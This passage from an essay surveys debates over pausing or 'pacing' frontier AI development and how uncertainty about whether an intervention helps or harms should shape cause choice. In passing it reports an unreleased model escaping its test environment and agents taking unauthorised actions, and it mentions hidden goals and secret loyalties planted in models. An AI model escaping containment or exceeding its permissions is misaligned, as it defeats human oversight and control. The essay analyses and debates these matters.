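Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that nobody could end a pause. Temporary moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering became permanent, and American regulators stopped the construction of new nuclear plants for decades. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release a large overhang or require ever harsher enforcement, since cheaper chips would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Belrose opposed even an ideal global pause because the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

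Alexander found the fear of world dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. Heninger likewise argued that regulation has stalled single industries, such as nuclear power, while the rest of society carried on.

Alexander worried more about stagnation. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance of catastrophe or serious decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. On those figures, whether a pause reduces the overall risk depends on its length. If the second risk is exactly 50%, spread evenly over the century, and the two kinds of disaster are equally bad, a two-year pause adds a risk of about 1.4%. It would therefore have to cut the danger from AI from 20% to just under 19% to be worthwhile.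 A thirty-year pause adds about 19%, so it would have to cut the danger from AI to 1.5%. Alexander expected the other threats to take a few generations to build up, in which case an early pause would add less risk than this calculation assumes.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks there is a low risk that AI development would never restart. She compares the worry to that of a burning person who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case they are never warm again. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) replies in effect that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding. But earlier AI winters ended, so this argument supports expecting a long delay more than a permanent one. It also conflicts with the overhang argument, which assumes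 that investors keep paying for chips throughout the pause, so a critic who makes both arguments has to say which would happen.

### What campaigning does even if no pause follows

A campaign can do good or harm without winning a pause, and it may win a different pause from the one it wanted. Holly Elmore, who was then leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, urged the 2023 debaters to take their case to the public. Elmore argued that effective altruists were used to dealing with companies and regulators, but that most people in Western countries already disliked AI, which is an advantage in a democracy.

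The main worry about campaigning for a pause is polarisation. If one political party adopts the pause as its cause, the other may start opposing safety measures it would otherwise have accepted, as happened with climate policy in the United States. Belrose feared a culture war over when to lift a pause, and a campaign could start one much earlier. Grace thinks people exaggerate the danger of involving the public. Events in autumn 2026 are mildly reassuring, because support for slowing down came from more than one camp. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. A White House accord also backed outside evaluators inside AI companies. But these are the views of a few powerful people, and voters could still divide along party lines.

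Campaigning for a pause could reduce risk even if the most likely kind of pause would be harmful. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a sound international pause by 1 percentage point and the chance of a leaky national one by 4 points. If the sound pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points and the leaky one would raise it by 2, the campaign reduces the risk by 0.02 points overall (0.01 × 10 − 0.04 × 2). Polarisation could easily outweigh such a small benefit, for example by blocking a law that would have cut the risk by 0.05 points.

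### "Pacing" the frontier

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing progress without halting training. Companies would give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Karpf objected that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

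In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. One proposal was a waiting period of 60–90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

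In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the longer waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from an uncertain model. If they are roughly right, such a delay could hardly create an overhang, but it would also gain very little time.

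Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but no faster than it needed to stay ahead. The group accepts that rivals would catch up during a pause, and is willing to give up part of the lead for a chance at a deal.

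The group also objects to letting development continue until an auditor rejects a company's argument that its model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models, which would falsely reassure the public.

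### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Alexander attacked a different kind of campaign in a LessWrong post, *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition of SURA as the view that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their worried employees should resign, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

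Alexander still supports working for a global pause, called Plan A in the post. But Plan A will probably fail, and the fallback, Plan C, needs companies that take alignment seriously to be in the lead. They would race ahead, then use their lead to make one system safe and release it just before less careful companies caught up. If the most worried people have resigned, or their companies have dropped out, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C.

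How much damage to the fallback matters depends on how likely the fallback is to end well. Suppose Plan A, a global pause, has a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending well if it does, while Plan C, the fallback, has a 70% chance of ending well. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point then improves the overall odds by 0.2 points, while lowering Plan C's chance of success by one point worsens them by 0.9. To break even, a campaign would have to add 4.5 points to the chance of a pause for each point it took off Plan C's chance of success. If Plan C has only a 20% chance of ending well, about 1.3 points would be enough. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have good reason to accept damage to Plan C that others would not.

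Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that the fallback matters but doubted that campaigning damages it much. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could hurt Plan C, while reasonable ones probably help both plans, though it is unclear whether the effect is positive or negative. Decker (2026) sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies can take burdensome precautions only while they are ahead. If the leaders stopped, Decker argued, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

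Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that the plan amounts to open nationalism about AI, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up to beat the bad guys. Anyone, including the rivals, can reason that way about themselves. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way.

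Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thought Alexander had picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if nobody follows. Such a company risks a few months of its lead rather than its whole position. Irving also denies that a promise to stop if others do is always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were going to stop, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

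Two leading companies briefly stopped some training in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By 1 September Anthropic had also temporarily halted some training, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). So commercial pressure does not always prevent a company from stopping alone. But Anthropic was responding to unauthorised actions by its own agents, so the episode is poor evidence that one company's pause will lead another to follow.

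## How sign uncertainty bears on the choice of causes

Much of the dispute over a pause is about what governments and companies would do. In other cases, people agree on what a measure would do but disagree about a single number that determines whether it does more good than harm.

One such measure is to keep AI under control by limiting it to a few developers. Helen Toner, of the policy research centre CSET, said in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview that two leading developers can agree to slow down more easily than ten can, and that a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. But if they avoid disaster, a very small group then controls an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks such concentrations of power have usually ended badly for everyone else. Holden Karnofsky described the same conflict in his interview that year. Rob Wiblin, who conducted both interviews, said that the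 best policy depends on how likely each danger is, and that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of losing control by a tenth but adds 1 percentage point to the risk that some group uses AI to seize power. The table shows how the policy changes the sum of the two risks.

| Risk of losing control without the policy | Change in total risk (points) | Change if a power grab is half as bad (points) |
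|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.99 | +0.49 |
| 1% | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −4 | −4.5 |

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the policy breaks even at 10%. Two people at opposite ends of Wiblin's range could agree about everything the policy does and still disagree about whether it makes the world safer. Someone who gives both ends equal weight gets an average risk of about 25%, and at that level the policy lowers total risk by 1.5 points. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of averaging is reasonable.

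Some measures seem to avoid the conflict. Wiblin's example is research on detecting hidden goals in a model, which could expose both goals that arose by accident in training and secret loyalties planted to prepare a power grab. Toner wants companies to disclose more, governments to hire technical experts, and society to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Karnofsky doubts that any AI work stays neutral for long. Even alignment research shapes policy by changing how solvable the problem looks, and most policy either centralises or disperses power.

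### A small edge on a large problem

Karnofsky expects the odds of doing good to look worse the more people learn. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the odds would end up nearer "50+ε%" than 51/49, where ε is a very small number.

If the possible gain and the possible harm are equal, a project with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm has an expected value of 2% of the possible gain. At 50.1/49.9, that falls to 0.2%. A global health project with 90/10 odds has an expected value of 80% of its possible gain, so an AI project would need stakes 40 times as large to match it at 51/49, and 400 times as large at 50.1/49.9. A cause with enormous stakes could still have the higher expected value, but its advantage would be much smaller than the difference in stakes.

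Karnofsky works on AI safety anyway, because he thinks AI may be the most important thing that ever happens to humanity and a slight edge on it is worth having. He accepts that his own impact may be negative. He also thinks that someone with an outstanding opportunity in animal welfare or global poverty shouldn't drop it for mediocre AI work they dislike. When he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, people told him that anyone who understood AI would be crazy to spend time on such work, but he believes GiveWell's success later helped AI safety. Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded it, though his estimate of the odds does little to promote working there.

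### The argument from cluelessness

Karnofsky still thinks the odds slightly favour acting. Some philosophers argue that we can't say even that much.

Work on this question builds on Hilary Greaves's 2016 account of cluelessness. Almost any action, however trivial, eventually changes which people are born, and some of them will do great good or great harm. Greaves thought we could still choose despite this, because we have no reason to expect these effects to favour one option over another. She saw a harder problem in complex cluelessness, where we have many reasons on both sides about an action's long-run effects and no principled way to weigh them. In her example, malaria nets save children's lives, which might raise or lower the future population, and a larger population might be good or bad for the world.

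Andreas Mogensen argued that a single probability understates our ignorance in such cases, and instead used imprecise credences, which represent a belief by a range of probabilities. Under the decision rule he considered, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range.

Suppose a safety project will produce either a gain of 1 or an equally large harm, and its chance of backfiring is between 30% and 60%. Its expected value is +0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) at 30% and −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6) at 60%, so the rule recommends neither doing the project nor leaving it alone. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to the project would decide the matter if the two options were exactly tied, but here it only moves the range to between −0.1 and +0.5, and the rule still recommends neither.

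In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended the argument in a sequence of posts on unawareness, which means having thought of some possible consequences only vaguely or not at all. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. He illustrated this with research on controlling AI, using numbers he called wild guesses. Suppose the research makes permanent rule by misaligned AI 2 points less likely and permanent rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, with nearly all the remaining probability going to futures of no value. If the future under AI is worth 0.7 on some scale and the future under humans is worth 2, the research does good in expectation (+0.006). If the future under humans is worth only 0.2, the research does harm in expectation (−0.012), even though it achieved what the researchers intended.

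DiGiovanni's full argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, which means caring equally about everyone affected, we need some reason to expect that it would come out ahead if we could add up all its consequences.
- If our picture of those consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and we shouldn't make one up by forcing a precise estimate or a best guess.
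- Our picture is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or care for those they love. His conclusion doesn't favor inaction, because the sign of inaction's effect is uncertain too. In the example above, leaving the project alone is between 0.4 worse and 0.2 better than doing it. It is therefore a misunderstanding to use cluelessness as an argument against AI safety work.

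In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays. The judges awarded prizes to three but withheld the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an essay good enough to change the debate. Mogensen and DiGiovanni were two of the three judges, so their unchanged views are weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

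### Whether every consequence has to count

Some critics reject the first premise. One entrant in the competition pointed out that a weak chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would play. But players have tested that rule over millions of games, and no rule for improving the far future has a comparable record.

Charbel-Raphaël, who co-founded the AI safety training programme ML4Good, defends a narrower case for reducing extinction risk. He argues that people need only identify a specific danger and find something that plausibly reduces it, without forecasting everything until the end of time. Survival also lets later generations correct mistakes.

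Survivors could also make the future worse, and nobody knows who will be in charge. Karnofsky raises this objection to policies meant to keep a government's options open, because a bad government will use those options badly. The narrower case seems strongest for someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today and their children from dying in an AI catastrophe. That person doesn't need to estimate the value of a civilisation spread across the galaxy. But they still need to know whether a particular project makes the catastrophe less likely, and critics of a pause dispute that a pause would.

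### Best guesses and ranges

Defenders of precise probabilities reject the second premise. One, a forecaster writing on the EA Forum, recalled being asked in December 2017 whether any other EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. The forecaster knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and guessed 10%, and no country scheduled one. Across many such questions, the forecaster's average error score was about 0.23 (lower is better), compared with about 0.32 for the typical participant and 0.5 for someone who always answered 50%. So quick guesses about complicated matters can contain information that people would lose by refusing to give a number.

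DiGiovanni replies that these questions concern familiar politics, while the long-run value of an AI policy depends on things nobody has observed. Skilled forecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by orders of magnitude after long debate. His reply is convincing about the far future but less so about the next few years, because whether a law will pass or a company will evade it is much like the questions forecasters answer well.

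Even people who accept ranges of probabilities may dislike the rule that every probability in the range must favour the same option. In the example with a backfire chance of 30% to 60%, the project has a positive expected value across two thirds of the range, but the rule gives no recommendation because the value is negative across the rest. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize in the competition, proposed degrees of justification instead. One measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The project's midpoint is +0.1 and its half-width is 0.3, while doing nothing is always worth zero, so the project is favoured to a degree of one third.

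But nobody knows exactly where their range of reasonable chances of backfire ends. If the top is 70% instead of 60%, the midpoint falls to zero and the preference disappears. A judge raised the same worry about fuzzy boundaries.

Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that the rule can still exclude some options. Suppose option A is worth +10 and option B −10 on one view of the future, and the reverse on another, while option C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both views, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B does, because its expected value is zero on each. This gives a clueless person a reason to reject C. The argument doesn't help much with a choice like whether to stay at a cautious AI company or leave to campaign for a pause, since each option may be the best on one view and terrible on another.

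### The search for a sign flip

The third premise is a claim about how much we know. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill denied it for AI in 2021. They thought no reasonable range would include a probability at which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that this greatly understates how often such work might do harm. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible for AI safety spending as a whole than for any one project, because reasonable people think some projects, such as campaigns for a unilateral pause, have negative expected value.

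DiGiovanni also borrows a historical example from Greaves and MacAskill, who imagined medieval people trying to improve the far future. These people might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of speeding up science. DiGiovanni argues that if earlier altruists missed what mattered most, we are probably missing something too.

In July 2026 DiGiovanni answered questions about this on the EA Forum (*AMA*, Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026). One questioner asked for the clearest case in which a new consideration had turned confidence that an action was good into confidence that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to get people to eat less beef. If people switch to smaller animals, many more animals may suffer for the same amount of meat. But the questioner had already seen that point in a 2007 blog post and considered it a known risk.

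They also disagreed over early warnings about AI, which helped inspire the founding of several leading AI companies. DiGiovanni thinks most early advocates considered this work positive in expectation. The questioner thought most had been unsure, and noted that Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing notice to an idea. At an EA conference in 2015, someone had told the questioner that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was doing net harm for this reason. On this view, people knew of the risk but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni replied that they had only a rough idea of how the harm would come about.

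Research and open disagreement can improve the next estimate of a known risk that people misjudged, but people can't estimate a risk they haven't noticed. In AI safety, the evidence so far mostly supports the questioner, since people had known of the dangers on Elias Schmied's list for years. But the movement is too young to show much about effects over centuries. Another participant in *AMA* offered gunpowder as an older example of an unforeseen risk, because the people who discovered it were looking for eternal life and could hardly have foreseen modern war.

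### What it changes for money and careers

One common response to sign uncertainty is to fund research and training instead of direct work. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project from a longtermist perspective, he found it nearly as likely to do net harm as net good. He ended up funding almost entirely work that builds knowledge and trains people.

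Sign uncertainty also affects training, because its value depends on what the trainees do next. In one assessment, about 186 of 340 ML4Good alumni were working in AI safety, and by participants' own estimates about half of that work would not have happened without the programme, which amounts to roughly 93 extra people. If we don't know whether their work helps or harms, we can't tell whether the training did good. There is a stronger case for research into whether an intervention helps or harms, if the findings could change a decision. In the power-grab example, a study that moved a funder's estimate of the probability of losing control from 20% to 5% would reverse the conclusion about the policy.

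Others favour reversible steps. A temporary reporting rule is easier to abandon than a permanent agency, and a funder can stop a small grant that goes badly. This approach limits the damage from mistakes that people notice in time. It helps less with a careless warning or a published technique, which nobody can take back.

A funder can also pair measures that have opposite side effects. If a second measure reliably removes the 1 point of power-grab risk that the first one adds, the pair lowers total risk whether the chance of losing control is 0.1% or 50%. It is hard, though, to find a second measure whose effect is that predictable.

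People who want to be fairly sure of doing good may decide to leave AI safety. Karnofsky suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty for those who want a reliably positive impact on a smaller scale. In 2025 Jesse Clifton, the competition's third judge, developed "bracketing", a more formal route to the same choice. Someone who brackets sets aside the effects they can't weigh and decides based on the rest. Malaria nets save children now, and their effects on later centuries are unclear, so someone who brackets would judge the nets by the children they save. Bracketing treats the other effects as giving no reason either way, which is different from assuming that they add up to zero.

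The result depends on how people group the effects. DiGiovanni points out that one could just as well count only some possible far future that the nets make less likely and ignore everything else, including the children. Impartial Partially, whose essay shared second prize, tries to avoid arbitrary grouping by considering whether an action is better or worse for each person, leaving out those for whom this is unclear, and adding up the rest. The judges liked the reasoning but doubted it would settle many choices, because malaria nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

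Bracketing doesn't necessarily count against AI safety either. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, most of the people it threatens are alive now. But setting the far future aside doesn't change the trade-off between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of concentrating power, since both could happen soon.

Models that compare causes can include ordinary backfire risk fairly easily. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that includes the chance that a project to reduce existential risk raises it instead, which lowers the project's expected value. But if a user thinks the chance of backfire is anywhere from 30% to 60%, the expected value could be positive at 30% and negative at 60%.

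### Holding every cause to the same test

People often judge AI safety by its effects over billions of years but malaria nets by the number of children who survive, which is bound to make AI safety look less reliable. Karnofsky thinks that if we judged nets by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they do good would also be very close to 50/50. Greaves used nets as an example when she introduced the idea of complex cluelessness. A donor who moves from AI safety to global health because of AI safety's distant side effects has to explain why the distant side effects of global health don't matter.

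Over a few decades, AI safety does seem to face more sign uncertainty than global health. Almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, Karnofsky says, some coalition is usually trying to do the exact opposite of whatever one is doing. This supports a larger discount for AI projects whose near-term effects are disputed, such as measures that concentrate power, and a much smaller one for projects that few people expect to do harm soon, such as better tests for hidden goals.

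The same test applies within AI safety. Critics of a pause say it could give less careful developers the lead, and critics of working at an AI company say it speeds up the race. Each side is right to question the other about backfire, but each also has to count the ways its own preferred course could do harm.
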